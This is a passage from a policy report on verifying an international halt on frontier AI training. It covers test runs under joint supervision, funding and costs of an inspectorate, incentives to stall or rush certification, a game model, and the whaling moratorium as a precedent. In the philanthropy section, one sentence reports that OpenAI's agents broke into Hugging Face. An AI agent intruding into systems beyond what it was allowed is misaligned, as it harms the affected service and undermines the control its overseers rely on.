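These limits apply only to the kinds of cheating the team tried, in the proportions it tried them. If all 300 trials use one disguise, they give no information about another. Kimpson's 188 detected episodes would imply a miss rate below 1.6 percent if they were independent, but all alternated training with inference on one chip, on one day. Whoever certifies the tools should therefore ask how varied the trials were, as well as how many there were. They may learn more from a smaller exercise with inventive attackers than from thousands of repetitions of familiar tricks.

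### Supervised test runs

Governments could remove some of the remaining doubt by allowing a few large training runs under joint supervision. The closest precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about how well they could measure each other's nuclear explosions, so each invited the other to bring its own equipment to a test. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September.

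The American method used a cable buried near the explosive. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast it shortened indicated the size of the explosion. Scientists could compare that result with distant seismic readings. The experiment helped the two governments agree on the measurement rules that finally brought their 150-kiloton limit into force.

In a similar experiment for AI, each country's inspectors would bring their own sensors to a data center in the other country. The company running the data center would declare part of the work and secretly add something forbidden, which the inspectors would try to find. Both teams would then see exactly what the cluster had done and could correct their tools. Unlike the nuclear tests of 1988, which stayed within the existing limit, the training runs would need an exemption. The MIRI draft already lets its technical body authorize some runs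 above 10^24 FLOP, so governments could add verification tests to the permitted purposes.

The runs could be short, since a cluster of 10,000 H100s reaches 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Stopping there would show what several days of continuous frontier-style training look like, but would not reveal faults that appear only after weeks. Afterwards, inspectors would watch the company erase the model, then use the random-data check on the machines' memory to confirm that no copy remained there. They could also shred the storage drives.

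Someone might still copy the model before its destruction. Inspectors would rely on network recorders and guards to prevent this, which are among the things they are trying to test. Researchers would also keep whatever they had learned from the run, even if no copy survived. Governments could greatly reduce both risks by repeating the training of an old model that anyone can already download. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and 10,000 H100s could repeat it in about nine days using the published method. A stolen copy would give nobody a new capability. The run would be well below the frontier, but large enough to test the tools on a cluster working continuously for more than a week.

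There would be too few supervised runs to estimate a tool's miss rate well, since a tool that catches five violations in a row could still miss almost half of all violations. But the runs can show whether the cheaper tests are accurate. Inspectors have better reason to trust the thousands of simulated attempts at cheating if the simulation correctly predicts the power signal of a nine-day run. If the prediction is wrong, they need to find out why before they license anything larger.

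## Who would pay for the work during a halt

Governments have not committed money to a verification regime for AI. The existing tools come from small public programs, charitable grants and a few startups, and much of the money behind them was meant for other purposes.

### What funders spend now

Most public money goes to problems related to verification. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a British research program, has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. Some of its fundamental security research could help inspectors, but checking training runs is not its purpose. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which mainly tests what AI models can do.

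American programs come closer to funding chip tracking. The grants site fundsforNGOs lists two that took applications until August 2026. One has about $5.9 million to help governments detect the diversion of export-controlled goods (*RFAs*, 2026). The other, from Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, offers $1 million to $50 million for a platform that verifies the origin of chips, other AI infrastructure and critical minerals (*CFPs*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, had $191 million in fiscal 2024 for everything from chips to aircraft parts.

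Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is one of the largest charitable funders. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across global health, animal welfare, AI and other causes. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, but verification is a small part of that field. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered technical governance and international coordination, with typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year.

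Grants specifically for verification are smaller. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy offered $2 million to $10 million for hardware that can check or limit how people use AI chips. It also considered a seed grant of the same size for a new organization that would build working flexHEGs, the sealed guarantee processors, within two to three years. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a funding call that closed in October 2026, has about $10 million for a broad set of topics, including how smaller countries could act as neutral parties in verification. Some work depends on a single researcher, such as Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, which seeks money for proofs that show a training run used a stated amount of compute and reveal nothing else about it. A reviewer on the same page doubts that such proofs will ever be cheap enough for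 frontier training.

Private investors put $13 million into Lucid Computing, a company of fifteen people, in a seed round that closed on November 4, 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) describes Lucid's product as a cryptographic receipt showing which model ran and on what machine. Lucid also keeps a registry of enrolled chips and checks their location. For now it earns revenue from engineering services and renting out computers, and it will spend part of the new money on a cluster dedicated to AI verification.

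The two American calls, Longview's grants and Lucid's seed round add up to about $79 million at most. Some of that will go to tracking minerals and to Lucid's ordinary commercial work.

### What the work would cost

Published cost estimates mostly cover development, such as Petrie and Aarne's estimate of $10 million to $100 million for governable chips. Harack and colleagues expect some agreements to need "major investments in developing and installing verification infrastructure". The cost of a whole regime depends mainly on how many sites it covers and whether every chip needs its own device.

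The figures below are assumptions for a regime with 500 large sites.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research and adversarial testing | Five competing designs at $100 million each | $0.5 billion, once |
| Recorders, sensors and cameras | $2 million a site | $1 billion, once |
| Installation | $1 million a site | $0.5 billion, once |
| Trusted facilities for re-running samples | Ten at $50 million each | $0.5 billion, once |
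| Inspectors | Ten a site at $300,000 a year each | $1.5 billion a year |

This comes to $7 billion over three years, almost two thirds of it for inspectors. The same money would have bought about 220,000 H100s in 2025, roughly enough for two sites the size of Colossus when it opened.

The total depends most on the design of the devices. The example assumes that recorders sit only at the edge of each cluster. If governments instead fitted an add-on device to each of 20 million existing chips, and each device cost 1 percent of an H100's price of about $31,000, the devices alone would cost $6.2 billion. At 5 percent, they would cost $31 billion. The total also depends on the number of sites. Ten inspectors at each of up to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts would cost almost $4 billion a year.

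For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has €171.4 million, or roughly $200 million, for nuclear verification in 2026 (*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). The inspectors in the example would cost more than seven times as much, mainly because they live at the sites, while most nuclear inspectors visit. IAEA inspectors spend roughly 14,000 days a year in the field, and 5,000 resident inspectors working 220 days each would spend 1.1 million. The $300,000 per inspector in the example would also have to cover laboratories, equipment and analysts, as the IAEA's budget does. Governments could save a great deal by replacing some resident inspectors with cameras and recorders, once they trusted the equipment.

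Leaving chips switched off during a halt would cost far more than the inspectors. If 20 million chips cost $31,000 each and last five years, their owners lose about $10 billion in value for every month the chips sit idle, which is more than the whole regime in the example costs over three years. David (in Somerville) similarly argues that having the tools closer to ready makes a treaty less costly and therefore more likely. But the owners bear the loss from idle chips, while governments would pay for most of the tools, so showing that the tools cost less than idle chips doesn't by itself get them funded.

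### Contributions from states

Governments usually pay for international inspectors through assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues set by a formula. A halt on training would not directly reduce these dues. If the halt caused the stock market to fall, tax revenue would fall too, but $1.5 billion a year is a tiny part of the American or Chinese budget. Dues can also continue indefinitely. States have paid since the 1990s for the network that monitors for nuclear tests, although its treaty has never entered into force.

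Late payment is a more serious weakness. The EU expressed concern that unpaid contributions to the IAEA had reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. The United Nations had arrears of $1.586 billion on December 1, 2025, according to IISD, a policy institute, and its 2026 budget abolishes 2,900 posts. In both the IAEA and the UN General Assembly, a state can fall two years behind before it loses its vote. In the earlier example with 10,000 hidden chips, the first controls hold for about two years, so an AI inspectorate would need a much shorter grace period.

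Even states that pay may not let the budget grow with the work. For 2026 and 2027, the IAEA's members rejected a budget increase to match inflation and kept the budget at the same number of euros. The agency must also seek €159.4 million in voluntary contributions for its 2026 operations. The EU said that safeguards would probably need more funding as the amount of nuclear material under inspection grows, and criticized the agency's reliance on voluntary contributions for nuclear security. The number of chips grows much faster than the number of reactors, so a fixed budget would be a bigger problem for AI inspectors.

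A large contributor can also use its position against the inspectors' leadership. In 2002 the United States, the biggest contributor to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, led a successful campaign to remove its director-general, José Bustani, whom it accused of mismanagement. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The formula for dues affects how much leverage each government has. Under the UN's current scale, the United States would pay 22 percent of the $1.5 billion and China 20 percent. If governments instead paid in proportion to the AI compute added in their countries since 2022, the United States would pay about 72 percent and China 10 percent. That would be fairer to countries with few data centers, but Washington could then stop most inspections by withholding its share.

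### Levies on chips and fees from companies

A levy of $150 on each of 10 million new chips a year would raise $1.5 billion, enough to cover the full cost of the inspectors in the example. It would add about 0.5 percent to the price of an H100. Governments could collect the levy at the factory, where inspectors would already be counting the chips.

A halt may close chip factories until chip tracking works, so a levy on new chips would raise the least money in the first months, when governments have the most to install.

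A yearly charge on existing chips would avoid this. The world's stock is about 43 million H100-equivalents, so a charge of $35 on each would raise $1.5 billion. Most owners could easily afford that, since an H100 running all year uses almost $1,000 of electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The charge would give owners a small reason to leave chips off the register, and owners of chips that inspectors had switched off might refuse to pay. Governments could exempt those chips, but inspectors would then lose income whenever they shut down a site, giving them a financial reason to leave it running.

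AI companies could also pay for inspections of their own sites. They could probably afford to at first, because a halt would end their spending on large training runs while they went on selling access to existing models. But inspectors chosen and paid by a company might avoid offending it. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

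The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a better arrangement. It recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but Congress sets the budget and the companies cannot choose their inspectors. An AI inspectorate could use company money in the same way if the treaty fixed the fees and a common fund paid the salaries. This would protect inspectors from the companies, but not from a government that collected the fees and failed to pass them on. Most of the fees would come from American companies, so the fund would depend mainly on the US government.

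### Philanthropy and the price of AI shares

Philanthropy can pay for work that governments are not ready to support. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the infrastructure built by groups like Redwood Research would not exist without such funding. Redwood, which studies AI risks, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. The following summer, OpenAI brought Redwood in to help analyze how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Berger also expects regulators to hire some of the experts whom donors now support.

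Much more money may be coming, but a large part of it depends on AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10 percent of that a year, it would come to about $37 billion, which Berger rounds to $40 billion. Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that roughly $300 billion in new wealth will go to philanthropy over several years. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding would rise and fall with the companies' worth.

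A training halt would severely test that dependence. Suppose donors still hold all of Ransohoff's $370 billion in AI shares, spend 10 percent a year and give 5 percent of that spending to verification. The 5 percent is an assumption, probably a generous one.

| Fall in AI share prices | Total giving a year | Giving to verification a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $37 billion | $1.85 billion |
| 50 percent | $18.5 billion | $0.93 billion |
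| 80 percent | $7.4 billion | $0.37 billion |

Before a halt, donors could pay for every inspector in the example. After an 80 percent fall, they could pay for a quarter of them, which would still cost several times what funders spend on verification now.

A halt could lower AI companies' share prices, though it is uncertain by how much. Investors value these companies largely for their expected growth, and a ban on better models would remove much of it. But the companies would save the cost of training, and their current models would take longer to become outdated. A short halt with a believable end would probably lower prices less than one that might last decades.

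The dependence also varies between donors. Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away so far came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Facebook's parent company still earns its money mainly from advertising. Tuna said in an interview with Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that other donors had provided over $200 million of what Coefficient directed in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation is more exposed because its wealth is mainly its stake in OpenAI. Any donor can reduce the risk by selling shares early and putting the cash into a fund for verification, but pledging shares does not reduce it.

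Selling the shares would not settle who controls the inspectors. Smith describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic's executives, although Berger denies that it is the "Anthropic Foundation". If people who became rich from Anthropic paid for inspections of OpenAI, OpenAI could reasonably question the results, and Beijing would have even less reason to trust inspectors paid by American donors. Donors are better suited to funding published research and open designs, which others can check, than to paying inspectors.

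### Paying for tools when nobody knows the end date

A company that makes inspection equipment has to invest before it knows whether the halt will last long enough for anyone to buy the equipment. Suppose a device costs $100 million to develop and would bring in $200 million from sales to governments. If the company sees a 40 percent chance that the device works and governments still want it, it expects $80 million in sales and doesn't build it. If governments promise in advance to buy any device that passes the tests, only the technical risk remains. With a 70 percent chance of passing, the company expects $140 million in sales and goes ahead.

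Advance purchase commitments have worked for vaccines. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidize pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received the subsidy only for vaccines that met a set standard and that countries had asked for. Some of those vaccines were already close to approval, so the pledge probably did more to expand production than to start new research. For AI verification, such commitments would likewise suit network recorders better than enclosures that must withstand a state's attack, because engineers have already partly tested the recorders.

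The promise to buy has to hold even if the halt collapses, or the company will again have to guess what will happen in politics. The buyer also shouldn't decide whether a device passes, because a government could fail a good device to save money, or might pass a bad one because it had already spent heavily. If only the United States bought the devices, China would suspect that the makers had designed them to suit the US. It would help if both governments ordered the devices jointly and approved a separate team to test them.

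Governments could set aside money for inspectors' salaries when they sign the agreement. Three years of the example regime would cost $7 billion, and five years $10 billion. If each payment needed approval from both Washington and Beijing, either could stop inspections by refusing, so payments could instead continue automatically unless both objected. The fund would protect inspectors' pay from late dues and falling share prices until it ran out. An endowment that paid $1.5 billion a year indefinitely would need $37.5 billion at a 4 percent return, and no parliament is likely to approve that much for an untested institution.

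Milestone payments depend on progress rather than dates. NASA used them from 2006 to develop private cargo spacecraft, paying SpaceX as it completed agreed steps. When Rocketplane Kistler failed to raise the private money it had promised, NASA ended their agreement and used the remaining funds to support a different firm. An AI program could pay one sum when a recorder keeps up with a busy site and a larger one when it survives an attack by an independent team. Small companies would still need some cash upfront, because a firm the size of Lucid cannot wait years for its first payment.

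A badly chosen milestone can also distort the work. If payment depended on detecting a fixed set of disguises, developers would build detectors for those and neglect the rest. Testers could keep some of the disguises secret, but then the companies and both governments would have to trust the testers' judgment. A panel with members from several countries could judge the results under a deadline, with automatic payment if it failed to decide in time. This would keep a single payer from withholding money by never reaching a verdict.

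### Customers who would buy the tools anyway

Investment in verification tools is safest when the tools are useful without a halt. Companies already want proof that a cloud provider kept their data in a particular country or ran the model they paid for, and Lucid sells its receipts partly for these purposes. Exporters need to show where their chips are. Longview notes that AI companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training models that a thief could copy as simple files, so they have their own reasons to buy secure hardware. These customers would still exist during a halt, and AI companies might worry more about theft then, since a stolen model would stay near the frontier for longer.

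Most commercial customers need weaker protection than rival governments do. Longview distinguishes three types of adversary: ordinary companies that aren't trying to break the rules, covert adversaries that would cheat if they could avoid detection, and overt adversaries that don't mind getting caught. Longview thinks hardware is most useful against the covert type, which includes a government secretly breaking a treaty. A bank that wants proof of where its data is stored has little reason to pay for a device that a foreign intelligence service cannot open. The commercial market can keep engineers employed and pay for the basic parts, but governments would have to cover the extra cost of making those parts secure against a state.

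Commercial suppliers also have a conflict of interest. Lucid rents out computers together with the receipts that certify them, partly because the guarantees are strongest when one operator controls the whole system. During a halt, it would be both an inspector and the owner of an inspected site. Governments could buy its devices and have someone else run the checks, provided the designs were open enough for a competitor to build and repair them. Open designs would also let both governments keep using the equipment if Lucid failed or was bought by a rival AI company.

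## Who gains from finishing early and who gains from delay

Even with enough money, the verification tools could be late or unready, because many of the people who would build and judge them care whether AI training resumes. If the moratorium ends when verification is finished, anyone judging a network recorder is also helping to decide whether training resumes. People who want to resume training have a reason to finish the tools, or to declare them finished too soon, while people who prefer the moratorium have a reason to keep finding faults. Either group can argue in purely technical terms, and either will sometimes be right, since no inspection tool catches everything.

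### What each actor wants

Most actors have reasons to push in both directions.

| Actor | Reason to hurry | Reason to delay | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | Train again while they are still ahead | Their current models stay the best on sale | Large clusters, training software, old power and network records |
| Trailing AI companies | They cannot overtake anyone during a halt | The first licenses may go to the leaders | Smaller test sites, lobbying |
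| Chipmakers | Sales that depend on working chip tracking | Costly security features, exposure of trade secrets | Chip designs, firmware keys, factory records |
| The state ahead | Use its lead | Keep its lead | A vote, access to most of the world's sites |
| The state behind | Escape a ban that keeps it behind | Gain time to build up its own chip industry | A vote, access to its factories and data centers |
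| Safety advocates | Replace a fragile ban with a lasting agreement | Keep dangerous models from being built | Skill at breaking tools, public trust |
| The inspectorate | More work once training resumes | Blame for any run it misses | Test results and inspection reports |

A leading company can profit from a halt or from its end, so rivals will suspect its motives whichever it asks for. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development, if anyone could do it effectively, "would likely be a good thing", as quoted in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Anthropic also offered to help build the systems a credible pause would need, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had confidentially filed to go public three days earlier, soon after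 a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. The Fudan analysis also reports that some analysts suspect a pause would keep new competitors out and prolong Anthropic's advantage. The timing proves little about the company's motives, because a company that sincerely feared its own technology might have published the same text. But Chinese negotiators may well be similarly suspicious when an American company vouches for a verification tool.

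The leading companies also own what the engineers need for testing. They could slow the work by citing customers' privacy and handing over incomplete power records. They could also speed it up by offering their sites for the first trials, in which case the standards would probably fit their software better than anyone else's. A trailing company might prefer that everyone wait for a regime that covers its sites too.

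Chipmakers have already shown that their views of what is feasible can depend on the consequences for them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's own staff privately told him the company could implement them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But independent experts interviewed by Reuters about an earlier Foster proposal agreed that the technology was readily available. During a halt, Nvidia's incentive could reverse. If it could sell only chips that inspectors can track, it would have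 a strong reason to call tracking feasible, and some reason to defend a tracking method that a smuggler could defeat.

It is harder to predict which government would stall. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American technological lead among the costs of their draft agreement, so Washington would have a reason to want training to resume. In Gan's model, however, a pause makes the leader's advantage last longer. Beijing might resent a ban that keeps its companies behind, or welcome the extra years for its memory-chip factories. Financial pressure to end the pause is stronger in the United States. Axios reported that a record one-third of American wealth was in shares tied to AI, so a long halt would hurt many voters directly.

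Safety advocates are among the best qualified to judge whether the verification tools work, but they may also gain from delay. MIRI's researchers have designed some of the main tools, and they favor a halt that could last decades. They would find real faults that companies missed, and they would have little reason to stop looking. Advocates who expect the first controls to fail within a few years should still want the tools finished, because better tools could also enforce a longer ban.

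A temporary agency usually has a financial reason to prolong its task. An AI inspectorate would have less of one, because it would still have to check every permitted training run after the halt. Its officials would worry more about blame. If they approve a verification tool that misses a secret run, they will face an inquiry. They are less likely to be blamed for delay, because nobody can point to the useful models that companies would otherwise have trained.

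### A two-state model

Suppose two states must both approve the finished regime. For each state, H is the yearly value of the halt and V is the yearly value of resuming training under verification. A state approves only if V exceeds H. The halt therefore continues if either state prefers it, however much the other would gain from resuming.

V depends on how good the tools are. Let B be the yearly value of resumed training if inspectors caught every violation, m the chance each year that the rival gets away with a serious one, and L the loss if that happens. Then

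V = B − mL,

and a state approves once m is below (B − H)/L. The table uses assumed values, with H = 100 and L = 1,000. It also assumes that the rival tries to cheat once a year, so m equals the tool's miss rate. The last column gives the number of varied trials, all successful, that would show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is low enough.

| Type of state | B | Highest miss rate it accepts | Trials needed without a miss |
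|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 130 | 3% | 99 |
| Cautious | 105 | 0.5% | 598 |
| Unwilling | 95 | None | No number is enough |

The eager state and the cautious state both want training to resume, but the cautious one needs six times as much evidence. The unwilling state would reject even a perfect tool. For the first 598 trials it can behave exactly like the cautious state, asking for more tests each time, and afterwards it can say that the trials were not varied enough. The MIRI draft makes this stalling easier because it is meant to let each government verify compliance to its own satisfaction, and no outsider can establish when a government is satisfied.

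A payment from the eager state to the unwilling one can sometimes end the deadlock. If inspectors caught every violation, the eager state would gain 30 a year from resuming and the unwilling state would lose 5, so any yearly payment between those amounts would leave both better off. The payment might be a concession, such as Washington relaxing its restrictions on chip sales to China. But a state that already wants to resume could then collect a payment by pretending to be unwilling.

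In the model so far, the halt can also last as long as either state likes. Suppose instead that each year it has a chance q of collapsing into an unverified race, which is worth R a year. A state that delays for a year gains H − V but risks losing V − R in every later year. For the unwilling state with a perfect tool, V is 95. If R is 50 and the state looks ten years further ahead, a year's delay gains it 5 and loses it 450q on average, so delaying is better only if q is below about 1.1 percent. At the 20 percent yearly risk of political collapse assumed earlier, even this state should approve.

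A government that expects to win the race, however, can gain by stalling until the halt fails. If its R is 98, a collapse leaves it better off than resuming under verification would. A fragile halt therefore puts pressure to finish early only on governments that fear a race. That pressure can also be excessive, because a government that expects the halt to collapse next month may approve a tool it knows is weak.

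### The whaling moratorium

The moratorium on commercial whaling is the closest precedent for a halt that lasts until inspectors are in place. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Its scientists could not agree on how many whales hunters could safely take. The decision required the commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and to "consider" setting other limits.

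The commission's Scientific Committee then spent more than eight years on the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe catches from uncertain data. The committee recommended it unanimously, but the commission declined to adopt it in 1993. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest, writing that the reasons "were nothing to do with science". An opponent of whaling replied in a letter to The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, that nobody outside the committee had shown that its computer simulations were right.

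In 1994 the International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure after all. Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994) judged that the moratorium was perhaps less than a year from ending. But the commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) barred the procedure's use until members had adopted a full scheme around it, including inspectors and observers.

The International Whaling Commission's members never agreed on a scheme for monitoring whaling, and the commission's *The 'moratorium'* describes the talks. In 2001 members still disagreed about how many international observers to require, how to track ships, how quickly whalers should report catches, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who should pay. In 2004 the chairman proposed a package with observers on most boats, a committee to review violations, and a fixed date on which the moratorium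 on commercial whaling would lapse. Whalers would have had to stay in national waters for about the first five years. Some governments objected to any link between the scheme and the end of the moratorium. In 2005 Japan proposed its own version, which needed three-quarters of the votes and got 23 in favor and 29 against, with five abstentions. By 2006 the talks were at an impasse, and the commission planned no further work.

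The moratorium is still in force. At a meeting in Tasmania that ended in October 2026, sponsors failed to win support for a resolution offering a path back to commercial whaling, and another member withdrew it on the last day (Mongabay, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). Whaling has continued anyway. Norway, which had formally objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Iceland left the commission, then rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempts it. Japan hunted under research permits for decades before leaving the commission in 2019. *Iceland towards ban on whaling* (Williams, 2026) reports that Iceland's government now plans to introduce a permanent ban in February 2027.

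Whaling countries accuse their opponents of obstruction. In *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, Morishita (2013), writing from a Japanese fisheries institute, says that whenever whaling countries accepted a condition, their opponents proposed another. He counts more than 40 meetings over more than ten years. He also argues that campaign groups raised more money while the conflict lasted, and that most governments lost nothing by opposing whaling. In 2010 the International Whaling Commission's leaders proposed a ten-year truce that would have permitted some whaling in exchange for much smaller catches. Morishita says many opponents preferred no deal, even though whalers could kill more whales without one.

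A position paper from the opposing side supports part of his case. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission*, written after the commission's 2008 meeting, opposes all whaling except limited hunting by indigenous communities, and lists conditions for an inspection scheme. Every member would have to accept the scheme without objection, and its completion would be "quite separate from" any decision on the moratorium, so a whaling country could have met every condition without getting closer to a legal hunt. The paper also says the catch-limit procedure, which the commission had accepted in 1994, needs updating.

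Opponents had good reasons for distrust, however. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015), in *What's the catch?*, report that the Soviet Union hid an estimated 178,811 catches over 30 years. They also compared Japanese and secret Soviet records from the North Pacific. In 1968 and 1969, Japanese factory fleets reported that 97 percent of the female sperm whales they killed met the legal minimum length, compared with 7 percent in the Soviet records. Allowing for the number of boats and days at sea, Japan reported about eight or nine times as many legal-sized females as the Soviet fleets. The ratio fell to 3.5 after international observers came aboard in 1972. Nobody has found secret records from the Japanese fleets, so the evidence that they falsified their reports is indirect, but it is hard to explain innocently.

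Trust was still low when the truce failed. Its terms relied on DNA registers, and *Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales* (2010) noted that nobody had reported an independent evaluation of Japan's register.

Distrust is a good explanation for the demand for observers and registers, but it does not explain why Britain wanted to keep even a finished scheme separate from the end of the moratorium. Britain resembles the unwilling state in the model, while some other members may have been only cautious. The voting rule left little reason to find out which members were unwilling and which were cautious, because any group with more than a quarter of the votes could keep catches at zero. The 1990 deadline added little pressure, since it only required members to consider a change.

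A training halt would burden the countries that maintain it much more than the whaling moratorium does. Few voters in London miss whale meat, but many would notice falling share prices and slower progress in medicine. Governments with large AI industries are therefore less likely to let work on verification take decades. They are also more likely to approve weak verification tools, and two governments that both wanted to resume training could agree to do so. Requiring both to approve the tools guards against premature certification only if at least one of them is worried about what the tools would miss.

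### Remedies and how to game them

Governments could write the technical criteria before the halt begins, such as requiring a recorder to catch 300 varied cheating attempts without a miss. At that point neither side knows which tools will work or whether it will later want to stall. But a government that expects to prefer the halt could insist on a test that no tool can pass. American trade associations have asked for proof that location tracking works "at a global deployment scale" before the Chip Security Act takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can prove that tracking works at that scale without deploying it. Those who want to finish early could choose tests that an existing product already passes.

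Fixed criteria also go out of date as people invent new ways to cheat. One solution is to allow a new test only after someone has demonstrated an attack that the old tests missed. This would block vague objections, but a government could keep such an attack secret and reveal it a week before the final vote. The rules could require testers to report attacks within a month of finding them, though it would be difficult to prove when a rival's laboratory found one.

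An independent certifier would give the verdict instead of the two governments. If each government named two members of a five-person panel, the fifth member would often decide the result, and a government that wanted delay could reject every candidate for that seat. It would be safer to appoint the panel before the halt and give its members long terms and protected funding, since a big contributor can push out an official it dislikes.

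The certifier would also depend on what others let it see. From 1976 to 1986 the United States sent two observers to Japanese coastal whaling stations. Their supervisor, whom Ivashchenko and Clapham quote, said that whalers sometimes sent the observers to the wrong station, hundreds of miles away, and that the observers were lucky to see half the landings. An AI company could offer its best-run data center for the trials and keep the others closed. Certifiers should choose the sites themselves, at short notice.

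Pressure to approve can also come from inside the certifying agency. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The plane went into service with a dangerous flight-control system, and two crashes killed 346 people. AI inspectors would be tempted to delegate similarly, because the engineers who best understand a large training cluster mostly work for the company that owns it.

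A deadline prevents endless talks, but its effect depends on what happens when it passes:

- If the halt continues by default, those who prefer it only have to wait, as opponents of whaling did.
- If training resumes by default, companies and governments that want no inspectors can delay the tools and then train without them.
- If the certifier decides alone, either side can withhold data until the deadline and then call the decision uninformed.

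The third default is the most promising if missing data count against whoever withheld them. A government that refused access to its sites would lose its right to object to the tool, and a company that refused would get no license. Deadlines still encourage haste. American drug regulators have worked to review deadlines since the 1990s, and researchers found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems, though the regulators disputed the analysis. Approval could therefore lapse after a year unless the tool passed a new round of attacks. A certifier could then correct a mistake in either direction more easily, although opponents would get a yearly chance to stop training.

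Partial resumption gives everyone something earlier. Owners might first get permission to run existing models, then to train at a few fenced sites, and finally to train more widely after a thorough search for hidden chips. But companies would have most of what they wanted after the second step, so they might lose interest and leave the search without its most powerful supporters. Governments could make the earlier permissions expire if the search fell behind schedule, but that would let an unwilling state cancel them by obstructing the search. Opponents may also fight hardest against the first small step. Campaigners treated the proposed whaling truce of 2010 as the end of the whaling moratorium, even though it would have kept the moratorium's text in place.

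Owners lose money on chips that must stay switched off until inspectors can verify them. This gives them a strong reason to help finish the verification tools, but also to lobby for easy tests or leave some chips unregistered. A government could weaken these incentives by compensating owners.

American sites would also bear far more of the cost than Chinese sites. In the earlier example, 20 million idle chips lose about $10 billion in value a month. If the chips are distributed like the compute added since 2022, American sites bear about $7.2 billion of that and Chinese sites about $1 billion. If Beijing delayed for a year, Chinese sites would lose about $12 billion and American sites about $86 billion, so Washington would be under much more pressure to accept a weak tool. Governments could reduce the imbalance by letting each country restart its chips when its own sites passed, even if the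 other country's had not. The country with more chips would then have more to gain from opening its sites early, but its rival could still refuse to accept the results.

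## Whether verification would be finished in time

In the earlier examples with 10,000 hidden chips, the first controls hold for eleven months to about five years, depending mainly on how fast algorithms improve. Published estimates of the time needed to build verification range from under two years to nine years. Much of that spread comes from differing definitions of "finished".

### Published estimates of build time

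| Source | What would be ready | Time | Includes research | Includes installation | Includes an international body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | One add-on security processor | Under 2 years | Yes | No | No |
| Harack and colleagues | Checks on data-center computing | "A few years", or within 5 | Yes | Yes | Only a jointly verified data center |
| Scher and colleagues | Old chips modified for secure monitoring | 3–7 years | Yes | Yes | No |
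| Petrie and Aarne | New governable chips in place of old ones at the frontier | 3.7–7.9 years | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scher and colleagues | New chips with secure mechanisms | 6–9 years | Yes | Yes | No |

The shortest estimate covers only the time needed to develop and test a design, which factories would still have to produce and inspectors install. The longest estimates also include the time it takes for new chips to replace old ones. Governments need that replacement for cheap inspection everywhere, but not for the first licensed training runs.

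A July 2025 study by Harack and colleagues comes closest to estimating how long the work required for those first runs would take. It allows five years for a serious effort but does not forecast when the work will end, and no government has started such an effort.

Verification could plausibly be ready in about three years for a handful of licensed sites, and in five for most of the world's large data centers. Both estimates assume that engineers don't have to wait for diplomats.

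### Steps that money cannot shorten

More money lets more teams work at once, but some steps have to follow others. Scher and Thiergart warn that parts of the research need "substantial serial time" and so must start early.

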